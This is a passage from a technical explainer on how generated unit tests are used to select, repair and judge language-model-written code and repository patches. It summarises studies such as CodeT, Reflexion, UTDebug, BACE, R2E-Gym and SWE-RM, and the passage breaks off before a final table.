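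The researchers also tried bugs from real Python projects. The share of bugs exposed fell from 13.5% to 7.1% when the models saw the faulty version instead of the corrected one. A bug counted only if all the tests a model wrote for that task were correct. Under the looser rule used in the table, the share fell only from 35.3% to 31.0%. These results cover only the 41 tasks, out of nearly 1,000, for which the models wrote any correct tests.

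Most of those models are now several generations old. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, used five newer ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also asked for a program and then for tests in the same conversation, as people often do with a coding assistant.

One study had models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, then looked for faulty ones. It excluded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. From the remaining faulty programs, it kept the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults were hard to find. In one arrangement, the faulty program appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer before the model was asked for tests. In the other, the model saw only the task description in a new conversation.

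Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. The difference ranged from 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points across the five models and was statistically significant for each. The detection rate fell about as much for GPT-5-mini, which reasoned before answering, as for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not.

Konstantinou and colleagues then checked whether the tests written from the description were simply more thorough. Both kinds of test ran about 95% to 99% of the lines. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults, meaning they less often used an input on which the faulty program gave a wrong output. They still detected more faults because their expected outputs were more often right. A model that had seen the code often found such an input but then recorded the program's wrong output as the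 expected one.

More elaborate instructions did not solve this. The researchers asked the models to summarize the code before testing it, to reason step by step, or to check their tests with a series of questions. When the models could see the code, all three methods detected 13 to 16 points fewer faults on average than a plain request with only the description. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and checked its tests with questions, but these detected fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

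Keeping the description next to the code also helped little, improving detection by only 1.9 points over showing the code alone. In the older study, adding the description to a faulty program had helped much more. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random, and some were probably so wrong that almost any correct test would expose them.

Even a poor description can be more useful than faulty code for writing tests. On MBPP, the researchers tried three deliberately weakened versions of each description, including one with vaguer words. Tests written from these versions detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code.

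### A false statement in the task description

Withholding the code doesn't help if the description misleads everyone who reads it. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding a false sentence to benchmark tasks. In HumanEval+ and MBPP, the sentence guaranteed that the input list was already sorted. In LiveCodeBench, it said that inputs never had more than 100 elements. The hidden tests stayed the same, so they still included unsorted or larger inputs.

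A model wrote 64 programs for each task and then a set of tests, and the program that passed the most tests was the one submitted. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers counted how often the submitted program was correct, and how often a correct program was among the 64 but a wrong one won. These are four of the eleven combinations of benchmark and model, each with the original description first and the false sentence second:

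| Benchmark and model | Submitted program correct | Correct program missed |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.8% → 72.0% | 4.7% → 12.0% |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini | 86.7% → 73.3% | 8.7% → 13.3% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.6% → 64.7% | 11.0% → 19.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 86.4% → 80.3% | 4.8% → 8.2% |

Over all eleven combinations, the share of tasks solved fell by 8.4 points, and the share where a correct program was available but not chosen rose by 4.3 points. So about half of the loss came from choosing badly, and the rest from having fewer tasks with any correct program. These selection failures became more common in every combination, but the increase was statistically significant in only four.

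The tests also changed. The share of lists that were unsorted in tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 40.6% with the original HumanEval+ descriptions to 21.8% with the false sentence added. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead had almost no effect. Tests without unsorted lists can't expose a program that works only on sorted ones.

More tests of the same kind made little difference. When He and colleagues raised the number of tests per task from 5 to 30, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B missed the same number of correct programs on HumanEval+ and 2.6 points fewer on MBPP. This is better than the table for b = 0.8 suggests, probably because the false sentence affects only some tasks and only some of the programs for them.

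A serious objection to this study is that a sentence guaranteeing sorted input changes the specification. A program that relies on that guarantee meets the description, and calling the program wrong means judging it by a different description from the one the model received. The researchers also told the test writer to stay within the input limits stated in the description, so a model that stopped writing unsorted lists was following instructions. A validator based on that description would have rejected tests with unsorted lists.

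The objection doesn't cover every failure. One HumanEval task gives two lists of numbers and asks whether exchanging elements between them can make every number in the first list even. The submitted program assumed that every number after the first even one in the second list was also even, which is false for sorted lists too, such as 2, 3, 4. The false sentence seems to have led to a careless shortcut, and the tests missed the mistake, though they could have exposed it without breaking any rule.

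An additional experiment gives better evidence about the tests because it kept the programs the same and changed only what the test writer saw. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had written the programs for HumanEval+ from descriptions that included the false sentence. Removing that sentence from the test writer's description reduced the share of tasks with a missed correct program by 2.9 percentage points when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the tests, 7.9 points with the 32-billion-parameter version, and 4.3 points with GPT-4o-mini.

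All of these models were small or already old in 2026. Missed programs became more common on MBPP for every size of Qwen2.5-Coder from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but that is one family of models. A newer model might flag the sentence as suspicious. The researchers also make no claim about how often real task descriptions contain false statements.

The study is therefore better evidence about mistakes in specifications than about misreadings of them. If a client writes that a list is always sorted and it isn't, the model will tend to assume a sorted list in both the code and the tests, so the tests will not reveal the mistake.

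### Writing the tests in a separate conversation

The easiest remedy is to have the model write the tests from the task description in a new conversation, without the code, so that the tests can't pick up mistakes from the earlier context. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, this raised the share of faults detected from about 14% to 25% without a better model or more tests.

Writing the tests from the description alone leaves the model and the specification unchanged. In one experiment that used this method, three-quarters of the faults still went undetected. CodeT also generated its tests this way, and most of its wrong choices on HumanEval still came from the model failing to understand the task.

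Sion and April tried separate conversations on larger programs with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It wrote three small services (for documents and payments, room booking, and equipment loans), each with ten requirements, and its own tests for them. In a new conversation, the same model then wrote another set of tests, first from the requirements alone and then with the code in view. They measured how many of 46 planted faults each set exposed, over five runs per service.

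The builder's tests exposed 85.1% of the faults, and the tests from the new conversation exposed 95.4%. The new conversation's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's tests did better on one, and the two tied on the other 34. In the new conversation, the tests the model wrote before seeing the code exposed most of the faults, and the tests it added afterwards exposed a few more.

This result is only indirectly about shared misunderstandings, because none occurred. The model's programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. Its own tests missed planted faults because they didn't check some behavior the model had programmed correctly. For example, a repeated payment request was supposed to count as the same payment even if the user had logged in again. The program handled this correctly, but the model's tests never tried it, so they would have missed a fault planted there.

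The new conversation also used a median of about 126,000 extra tokens. Some of the improvement may come from a second attempt at writing tests, which might have helped in the original conversation too.

### Having a different model write the tests

If one model's habits cause the mistake, a model with different habits might avoid it. In the earlier example, two readers both misread 6.4% of tasks because the same tasks confused both. If a different 10% of tasks confused each reader, both would misread only about 0.35%. The rate for two real models is probably between these figures, since they learn from much of the same text and some descriptions confuse almost any reader.

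Sion and April compared the same-model tests with tests GPT-5.5 wrote, also in a new conversation. GPT-5.5's tests exposed 85.1% of the planted faults, no more than the builder's own tests did. Claude Sonnet 5.5's tests did better than GPT-5.5's on thirteen faults and worse on none.

This is weak evidence against using a second model. The experiment used only one pair of models, so the difference may reflect how well each writes tests. The builder also had not misunderstood anything, so a second model had no misunderstanding to catch. The experiment does suggest that a different model is not automatically a better tester, and that whoever chooses one should measure the quality of its tests.

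A better test writer can help even if it makes some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. CodeT's results improved when a stronger model wrote the tests for a weaker model's programs, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better tests and how much came from the two models making different mistakes.

A second model doesn't help much either when the specification is wrong. In the experiment with the false sentence, GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model from another company. It missed more correct programs when it saw the sentence than when it didn't. A vote among several models has the same weakness, because all of them would read the same false sentence.

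### Anchoring the choice on trusted examples

Many task descriptions include one to three examples that a person wrote. Because the expected outputs did not come from the model, these examples can reveal the model's misreadings, whether those come from its context or its habits. They can also reveal some mistakes in the specification. For example, an expected output of 5 for the inputs 2 and 3 contradicts the word "product" in the description.

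*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) builds a selection method around such examples. The method gives every program and every generated test a 20% starting probability of being right, then updates these probabilities using the passing matrix. It treats the examples as certainly right throughout.

Each update multiplies the odds that a program is right by

P(result, if the program is right) / P(result, if the program is wrong).

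A correct program always passes a right test. If a program fails a trusted example, the top of this fraction is zero, so the probability that the program is correct falls to zero. If it passes, the top is 1 and the bottom is a, the chance that a wrong program passes a right test. With a at 0.3, as before, a pass multiplies the odds by 1/0.3, which raises the probability from 20% to about 45%.

The method then uses the programs to judge the generated tests. A pass counts in favor of a test only if the program that passed is credible enough. If correct programs never pass wrong tests, the program's probability has to be above

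(b − a) / (1 − a + b).

When a is 0.3 and b is 0.8, this threshold is one third. Below it, a pass is evidence against the test, because a program that is probably wrong is more likely to pass a wrong test than a right one. This happens only if b is larger than a, so whoever sets the values has to expect the code and the tests to share mistakes.

In the five-program matrix, suppose "2 and 3 give 5" is a trusted example. Both addition programs pass it, and the probability that each is right rises to about 45%. The other three fail, and their probabilities drop to zero. The two multiplication programs, which are among those that failed, pass "3 and 4 give 12", and this counts against that test. Once all five programs' results are counted, the probability that the test is right falls from 20% to about 5%. CodeT, which gives every program and test equal weight, would have chosen a multiplication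 program.

Silva and Perera repeat these updates over several rounds, while the model also writes new programs and tests based on the most promising ones. They compared BACE with CodeSIM, which has the model reason through the examples instead of generating tests. On LiveCodeBench problems from after March 2025, BACE solved a larger share than CodeSIM. Its lead was 5.4 percentage points when both methods used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 5.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.5 points for GPT-5-mini.

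These margins are for the complete system, so they don't measure how much the trusted examples contribute. The earlier CodeContests experiment is more direct evidence. Discarding programs that failed one example raised the share of problems solved from 1.0% to 9.9%. CodeT alone reached only 3.2%, and applying it after this filter gave 9.6%.

An example catches a mistake only if the mistake changes the output for that example. If the trusted example had been "2 and 2 give 4", both multiplication programs would have passed.

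### Looking for hidden assumptions in the code

Another option is to base the final decision on more than tests alone. He et al. had GPT-4o-mini read candidate programs and rate how much each depended on assumptions that the task didn't require, such as a particular order of the input. They then chose a program by combining this rating with the share of tests passed. They used this method only on tasks where other signs suggested that the choice was risky.

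When the description included the false sentence, ordinary selection with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 77.0% of HumanEval+ tasks. Generating more tests added 0.97 percentage points, and the ratings added 4.73. Combining ratings from several points of view, such as edge cases and shortcuts, added 5.40. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks, so a gain of 4.73 points is about eight tasks. The best version gained 2.7 to 3.3 points on MBPP and 0 to 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench.

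Much of this gain may not come from the ratings. For the risky tasks, the researchers also added new programs that the model wrote from the original description, without the false sentence. A simple rule gained 4.05 points without any ratings by preferring these new programs whenever their test scores were close to the best. Using the original tests to choose from the same enlarged set gained only 0.68 points.

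The researchers also gave the false sentence to GPT-4o-mini while it rated the programs. The gain was then 3.38 points, compared with 4.05 without the sentence. But the enlarged set still contained the programs written from the original description. Someone with a mistaken specification has no correct description to write new programs from, so the gain in practice could be much smaller.

The rating instructions also listed order as an assumption to look for, and this was the assumption the researchers had planted. A reviewer who doesn't know which assumption is false can still look for common ones, but may miss an unusual one.

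Having a reviewer judge the code without seeing the tests gets around a faulty context. A separate reviewing model may also have different tendencies. If the specification is wrong, though, the reviewer can only report that the program depends on a statement in it. For example, it can point out that a program works only on sorted lists, but it can't determine whether the user's lists are sorted.

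### Asking the user

Only someone who knows what the program is for can correct a mistake in the specification. Asking that person about one input on which the leading programs disagree can be enough to choose between the programs, so they don't have to review all the code or tests. Their answer also corrects a misreading that came from the model or its context.

A model can also ask about the description before it writes any code. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the requirements for the documents service. One was whether an instruction to ignore case applied to letters outside the English alphabet. Another was whether the label that identifies a repeated payment request could be empty.

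When Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote tests from the requirements in a new conversation, it raised each of these two questions in at least three of five runs. It never raised them as the builder, or when it saw the code from the start. The code already contained an answer to each question, which may have made the requirements look complete. GPT-5.5 never raised them either.

Asking about everything would take too much of the user's time. In that study, the model produced at least one question in 91% of the runs where it worked from the requirements alone. Sion and April did not measure how many of these questions a user would have found useful, or whether the answers would have improved the programs.

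The passing matrix can help decide which tasks to ask about. He and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict when selection would miss a correct program. It used 13 measurements that don't require hidden tests, such as how many programs passed every generated test and how many different rows the matrix had. On HumanEval+ programs from models it had not been trained on, the fifth of tasks it rated riskiest contained 64% to 80% of the missed cases. Of the tasks it flagged, 18% to 44% were missed cases. It was less accurate on MBPP, where the riskiest fifth contained about 40% of the missed cases.

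This prediction needs past tasks with known answers for training, and it concerns cases where the model wrote at least one correct program. If the user wanted addition but all the programs multiply and all the tests expect multiplication, every program passes every test and the matrix shows no problem. A user who sees the test "3 and 4 give 12" can still notice that the answer should be 7.

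## Repairing a program from its test results

If none of a model's candidate programs passes the tests, no selection rule can help much, but the failures may show what to fix. In *self-repair*, also called self-debugging, the model revises its own program:

1. The model writes a program and some tests from the task description.
2. A tool runs the program on the tests.
3. If the program passes them all, the loop stops and submits it.
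4. Otherwise, the model sees the program and some information about the failure, and writes a revised version.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until a program passes or the rounds run out.

A wrong test can make a selection rule pick the wrong candidate, and in a repair loop it can also turn a correct program into a wrong one.

### Kinds of feedback

The information in step 4 can take several forms. Suppose the program is `a * b` and the test is "2 and 3 give 5":

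| Feedback | What the model sees | Must the expected output be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The program is wrong | Yes |
| Outputs | For 2 and 3, expected 5 but got 6 | Yes |
| Error message | Nothing here; after a crash, the line and type of error | No |
| Trace | The values of the variables after each step, ending in 6 | No |

Error messages and traces are still useful for repair only if the task allows the test's input. Python also reports a failed assertion as an error, and that error depends on the test's expected output.

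If the expected output is wrong, a bare "fail" misleads the model about whether the program has a mistake. Showing the outputs does more damage because it also gives the model a specific wrong answer to match. A trace avoids both problems, but the model must still judge whether a value of 6 fits the description, and a model that misread "sum" as "product" will accept it.

Error messages are easier for a model to act on than wrong answers. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), seven models tried to repair their HumanEval programs using the benchmark's own tests. They fixed about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with syntax errors, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer.

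### A wrong edit and an early stop

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a HumanEval task in which GPT-4o broke its own correct program. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o's first program did this, but one of the tests GPT-4o wrote expected 1 when the right answer was 4.

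A wrong test can lead a model to break a correct program. For example, a program might have to find the last position in a list where the number is smaller than the one before it. For the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, counting positions from 0, the correct answer is 4. If the feedback is "expected 1 but got 4", an easy edit is to return the first such position instead of the last, which passes the test but solves a different task. GPT-4o likewise abandoned its correct reading of the description when it received the expected output. When it received a trace instead, it checked the steps and kept the original program.

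The loop can also stop too early. Suppose a program for the car repair task wrongly divides the cars evenly among the mechanics, and the model has written only two tests, one with a single car and one with two mechanics of equal rank. Both tests are correct but too easy to expose the mistake. The loop submits the program without revising it, even if the model could easily have fixed it after seeing a failed test.

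### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential repair method. GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each task. After a failure, it wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and used it in the next attempt. This raised the share of tasks solved from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP.

Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to false accepts. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. They considered false rejects less harmful, because the model might recognize a bad test and leave the program unchanged. But 40% of the programs that the tests rejected on HumanEval were correct, as were 59% on MBPP.

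The tests still helped. On 50 hard HumanEval tasks translated into Rust, the full method raised the share solved from 60% to 68%. Without tests, the share fell to 52%, because the model had no signal for when to stop and made harmful edits. Without the written explanations, it stayed at 60%.

According to Chen, Tao and colleagues, Reflexion also checked programs against the hidden tests before repairing them. That would keep it from changing correct programs that failed a wrong test, so its gain on HumanEval may be larger than a user without hidden tests could expect.

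### Repair with a model's own tests

Chen, Tao and colleagues removed this protection. Each of four models wrote ten tests per task and had up to two rounds to repair its program. The table gives the share of HumanEval+ tasks solved after two rounds. For comparison, one column shows the results with the benchmark's tests instead of the model's own.

| Model | No repair | Benchmark's tests, outputs | Own tests, pass or fail | Own tests, outputs | Own tests, trace |
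|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Repair helped every model when it used the benchmark's tests. When it used the models' own tests, both kinds of feedback that depend on the expected output made every model's results worse, and showing the outputs hurt results most. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but only 59% of its ten-test suites had all their outputs right. The repair loop requires a program to pass every test, so a correct program would fail on the other 41% of tasks.

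Traces did much less harm, but the evidence that they help is weak. The three gains in the last column are 0.6 percentage points each, which is one task out of 164. Traces may also have done less harm because a model that receives no report of a failure changes less.

The loop's effect depends partly on how many programs are correct at the start. If that share is p, and the loop fixes a wrong program with probability g and breaks a correct one with probability h, the share of solved tasks changes by

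(1 − p)g − ph.

Suppose the repair loop fixes 20% of incorrect programs and breaks 5% of correct ones. It then lowers the share of correct programs by 2.5 percentage points if 90% were correct at the start, but raises it by 10 points if only 40% were.

GPT-4o's results fit this pattern. On LiveCodeBench, pass-or-fail feedback from its own tests raised its score from 46.0% to 49.1%. But harder tasks don't guarantee a gain, because g can also be small. The same feedback didn't change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 55.8%, and showing it the outputs lowered its score to 49.3%. These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may write fewer wrong tests or recognize them more often.

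### How UTDebug limits the damage

Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, designed a repair loop called UTDebug for tests that may be wrong. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the description and the program, and writes several test inputs.
2. It predicts the expected output for each input eight times. The method keeps the most common answer if it gets more than half of the votes, and otherwise discards the test.
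3. The model sees one failed test and revises the program.
4. The method runs the revised program on all the tests. It keeps the edit only if the program now passes more of them, and otherwise restores the previous version.
5. The loop continues for a fixed number of rounds, three in the main experiments.

In the example with the falling list, suppose there are two correct tests alongside the wrong one. The original program passes the two correct tests. If their lists drop more than once, a program edited to return the first drop passes only the wrong test, so the method undoes the edit.

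The researchers tried the method on 325 wrong programs that models had written for MBPP+ tasks. They also made a set of 170 programs with subtler faults, each of which passed 50% to 95% of the hidden tests. The table gives the share of programs that were correct after three rounds of repair by two sizes of Qwen2.5 Coder:

| Tests used | 7B | 32B | 7B, subtle faults | 32B, subtle faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
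| None | 23.1% | 39.1% | 16.5% | 32.9% |
| Written from the description | 34.8% | 49.5% | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Aimed at the program | 32.9% | 50.8% | 24.1% | 40.6% |
| Aimed at the program, after training | 37.5% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 45.3% |

In the last row, the tests came from UTGen, a version of the same model with extra training in writing tests. The 12.35-point gain reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between the first and last rows for the 32B model on subtle faults. The gain over tests from the same model without the extra training was 4.7 points.

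For that model, tests written from the description were worse than no tests. Only about 25% of their inputs made the subtly faulty programs fail, so the loop probably accepted many of these programs too early. When the model saw the program and tried to make it fail, the figure rose to 52%.

Prasad and colleagues explicitly asked for a test that the program would fail, which may explain the apparent conflict between their result and the earlier finding that models write worse tests after seeing faulty code. Even so, when the 7B model tried to write such a test, its expected outputs for the subtle faults were right only 41% of the time, compared with 57% otherwise.

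Voting on the expected output helped more than undoing edits. With UTGen's tests and the 7B model, removing the vote lowered the result on the 325 programs from 37.5% to 26.2%, while removing the undo step lowered it to 34.4%. Every program in these experiments was wrong at the start, so the results don't measure how often the method breaks correct ones.

### Repairing or starting again

Each repair takes computation that could produce a new program instead, so comparing repair with a single attempt is misleading. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with generating the same number of programs independently. It used the tasks' own tests, which removes the problem of wrong expected outputs.

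On 300 APPS tasks, GPT-4 solved 5% more tasks by writing ten programs per task and repairing each failure once than by writing 20 without repair. It solved 3% fewer by writing two programs and repairing each failure ten times than by writing 22 without repair. A varied set of first attempts was more useful than many repairs of the same program. Better explanations of the failures also helped. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when people, rather than GPT-4, wrote the explanations.

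Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, examined which part of the feedback matters. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries on each MBPP+ task, again with correct tests. In one condition, the model tried again from the original description. In the other three, it saw its failed program with a notice that it was wrong, with the test results, or with the results and a request to explain the failure before revising.

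| Model | Fresh attempt | Notice only | Test results | Results and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The test results gave no measurable benefit over the bare notice, and the two smaller models did worse when shown their failed program. Verma attributes this drop to *anchoring*. When shown its failed program, a model wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. The drop was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, and at 7B the differences were too small to be conclusive.

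In Arimbur's tests, repair matched or beat resampling with the larger models. With up to five attempts per HumanEval task, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% by repair and 90.9% by resampling, while Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with resampling. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but the comparison is uneven because repair stopped at the first program that passed, whereas resampling used five programs for every task. The two methods also used different amounts of randomness.

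Even recent models differ in whether they do better with repair or repeated sampling. *CUDABeaver* (2026) compared the two approaches on faulty code for graphics processors, with five model calls per task. Four of the seven models did better with repair, and Qwen3.6-Plus had the largest difference, at 9.9 percentage points. Two did better with repeated sampling, including GPT-5.4, which did 5.6 points better. One did about equally well with both.

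Long repair loops are rarely worthwhile. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, model the effectiveness of attempt t as

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decline. It falls by half every ln 2 / λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, λ was 0.46, which gives a half-life of 1.5 attempts. Most of the models they tested lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn propose clearing the conversation at that point and starting again from the task description.

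Models fix the easiest faults first, which leaves harder ones for later rounds, so the decline doesn't prove that models get worse at debugging as they go. In Verma's experiment, about half of the total gain came within two retries in every condition. S* (2025), which also uses repair, stops after two rounds for a similar reason.

### When to accept, undo or abandon a repair

All of these comparisons with resampling used trusted tests. With generated tests, repair has a further disadvantage, because the model rewrites the program to fit the test. If the expected output is wrong, the new program may pass because it has copied the mistake. Some practical rules follow:

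- Repair a crash immediately if the task allows the input. If the outputs differ, check the expected one against the description, or get it in a second way, before showing it to the model. If nobody can check it, show the model a trace instead.
- Accept an edit if the program passes the failed test, still passes every trusted example, and passes more tests overall than before. Include some tests that the model hasn't seen during the repair.
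- Undo an edit if it breaks a trusted example or does not raise the total. Save the earlier versions, including the first, in case the failed test turns out to be wrong.
- Abandon the program after two rounds without progress, or sooner if the model keeps returning nearly the same code. Start again from the description in a new conversation, without the failed program.
- With a small model, try fresh programs before repair. With a larger one, compare both on past tasks with known answers, using the same number of tokens, and count the correct programs that repair breaks as well as the wrong ones it fixes.

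## Judging patches to real repositories

Most of the programs described so far are short functions that a model writes from scratch, but programmers more often change existing software. A project's files make up its *repository*, and a *patch* is a set of edits to those files. The task description is usually an *issue*, in which a user reports a bug or asks for a feature.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in most of the studies below, has 500 such tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue and the repository as it was before the developers resolved the issue, and has to write a patch. One task concerns SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17,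 5, 17)` should find 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

### Tests for old and new behavior

A repository usually comes with its own tests, which serve as regression tests. They rarely show whether the patch fixes the issue, because the project usually passed them with the bug in place. Checking the fix requires a *reproduction test*, which fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix. For the SymPy issue, this test could check that the result for the inputs 17 × 17, 5 and 17 includes 0.

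A test can behave in four ways on the original code and a correct patch:

| Original code | Correct patch | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | reproduces the bug |
| passes | passes | misses the bug, but may protect old behavior |
| fails | fails | rejects correct patches |
| passes | fails | enforces the bug |

Without a correct patch, a test writer can check only the first column, which shows whether a test fails on the original code. A test that wrongly expects 1 instead of 0 also fails on the original SymPy code, and so does a test that crashes because of a misspelled name. Both look like reproduction tests until someone runs them on a correct patch and they still fail.

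*SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for generated tests, scores tests on reproducing the issue, rejecting wrong patches and accepting correct ones. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and extra training scored 40.4% on reproducing the issue, 64.4% on rejecting wrong patches and 50.3% on accepting correct ones.

Running any test also requires a working installation of the project, with versions of Python and its libraries that suit the project's age. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe in *R2E-Gym* how they tried one combination of versions after another until an old project ran, a process they could only partly automate. Some tests need further preparation. For example, a test for the web framework Django may have to choose settings and create database tables first.

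### How R2E-Gym chooses a patch

R2E-Gym is a collection of more than 8,100 training tasks. Jain and colleagues used it to train a coding agent and two kinds of judge, one that runs tests and one that only reads. They combine them as follows:

1. The coding agent, which has 32 billion parameters, makes 26 attempts at the issue. Each attempt produces a patch.
2. A model judge with 14 billion parameters reads the issue, the patch and the full record of the attempt, and predicts YES (correct) or NO (wrong). Its score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), a number between 0 and 1.
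3. The method keeps the n patches with the highest scores.
4. It runs the repository's existing tests on these patches and keeps those that pass the most.
5. A testing agent writes scripts of ten reproduction tests. It can study the existing tests and run its drafts before finishing.
6. The method adds the number of generated tests a patch passes to the judge's score, and submits the patch with the highest total.

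Here is an invented example with four patches:

| Patch | Judge's score | Existing tests | Generated tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | all pass | 7 |
| B | 0.6 | all pass | 7 |
| C | 0.8 | one fails | 9 |
| D | 0.1 | all pass | 10 |

If n is 3, patch D drops out first, even though it passes the most generated tests. Patch C then drops out because it breaks an existing feature. A and B tie on the generated tests, and A wins 7.9 to 7.6. Since the number of passed tests is always a whole number, the judge's score in the last step only settles ties.

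These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| How the method chooses | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One patch, no choice | 34.4% |
| Model judge | 42.8% |
| Existing and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Model judge and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Model judge, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Any of 26 patches correct | 64.4% |

Each kind of judge improved at first as the number of patches grew, then leveled off at about 43% of tasks. Combined, they closed more than half of the gap between submitting one patch and always finding a correct one. More of the gain from running code came from the project's own tests, which already existed, than from the generated tests. Adding the project's tests to the model judge gained about 4.5 percentage points, and adding the generated tests gained another 3.6, or 18 tasks.

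The quality of the generated tests also mattered. When Jain and colleagues replaced their testing agent's tests with those from Agentless, an earlier system that writes tests without exploring the repository, the result fell from 51.0% to 48.8%. Extra computation could be better used to write more tests than more patches. Increasing the number of attempts at the issue from 16 to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the testing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, usually with less computation.

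### Why both kinds of judge level off

Most generated tests didn't help choose between the leading patches. Jain and colleagues looked at tests written by their own agent, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by Agentless. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. Many passed on the original code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the correct patch, mainly because the test itself crashed or contained a mistake.

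The 20% figure depends on a strict definition. Under the paper's formula, a test that every correct patch passes doesn't count if even one wrong patch passes it, although the test could still eliminate most of the wrong patches.

Toxic tests, which favor a wrong patch over the correct ones, were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for a few tasks. One reason to keep only the patches the judge scores highest before counting passes is that a low-scoring wrong patch can't then win through a toxic test. But the evidence that this filtering helps is slight. Without it, the method solved 49.8% of tasks instead of 51.0%, a difference of six tasks.

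The model judge's scores seldom tie, so it can nearly always separate two patches, but it can do so for bad reasons. Its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it saw only the issue and the patch, without the record of the attempt. In one SymPy task, the judge accepted a wrong patch, and its attention to the record was mostly on the coding agent's own claims that the fix worked. A coding agent's confidence is poor evidence that its patch is right. But the record also contains useful evidence, such as the output of commands the agent ran, so the lower result without the record doesn't prove that the judge relied mainly on the agent's claims.

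Tests without a separate judge may add little when the coding agent is stronger. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) makes eight attempts at each task, each producing a patch and some tests, and runs every attempt's tests on the other patches. The chosen patches solved 346 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, while the single attempts solved 334 to 343.

### SWE-RM: a judge that reads the whole attempt

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-RM* that a better judge might make generated tests unnecessary. They give two reasons. Tests only pass or fail, so they can't rank two patches that both pass. Good tests are also scarce, because the tests in real projects are often too specific and nobody has carefully checked most model-written ones.

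The judge SWE-RM works much like the one in R2E-Gym. It reads the record of an attempt and predicts YES or NO. It differs mainly in that it was trained on more examples and can read much longer records, up to 256,000 tokens. It has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time.

A higher token limit improved the judge's choices. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, typical of earlier judges, a version of the judge could score only 12.5% of the attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, and choosing with it solved 67.4% of tasks. At 256,000 tokens it could score all of them, and the result rose to 74.4%. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse as the number of patches grew, because a single wrong patch with a very high score can be chosen over correct ones.

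The next table compares judges that each chose from 32 attempts per task. DeepSWE is a 2025 coding agent with a test-based judge and a model judge, both developed from those in R2E-Gym.

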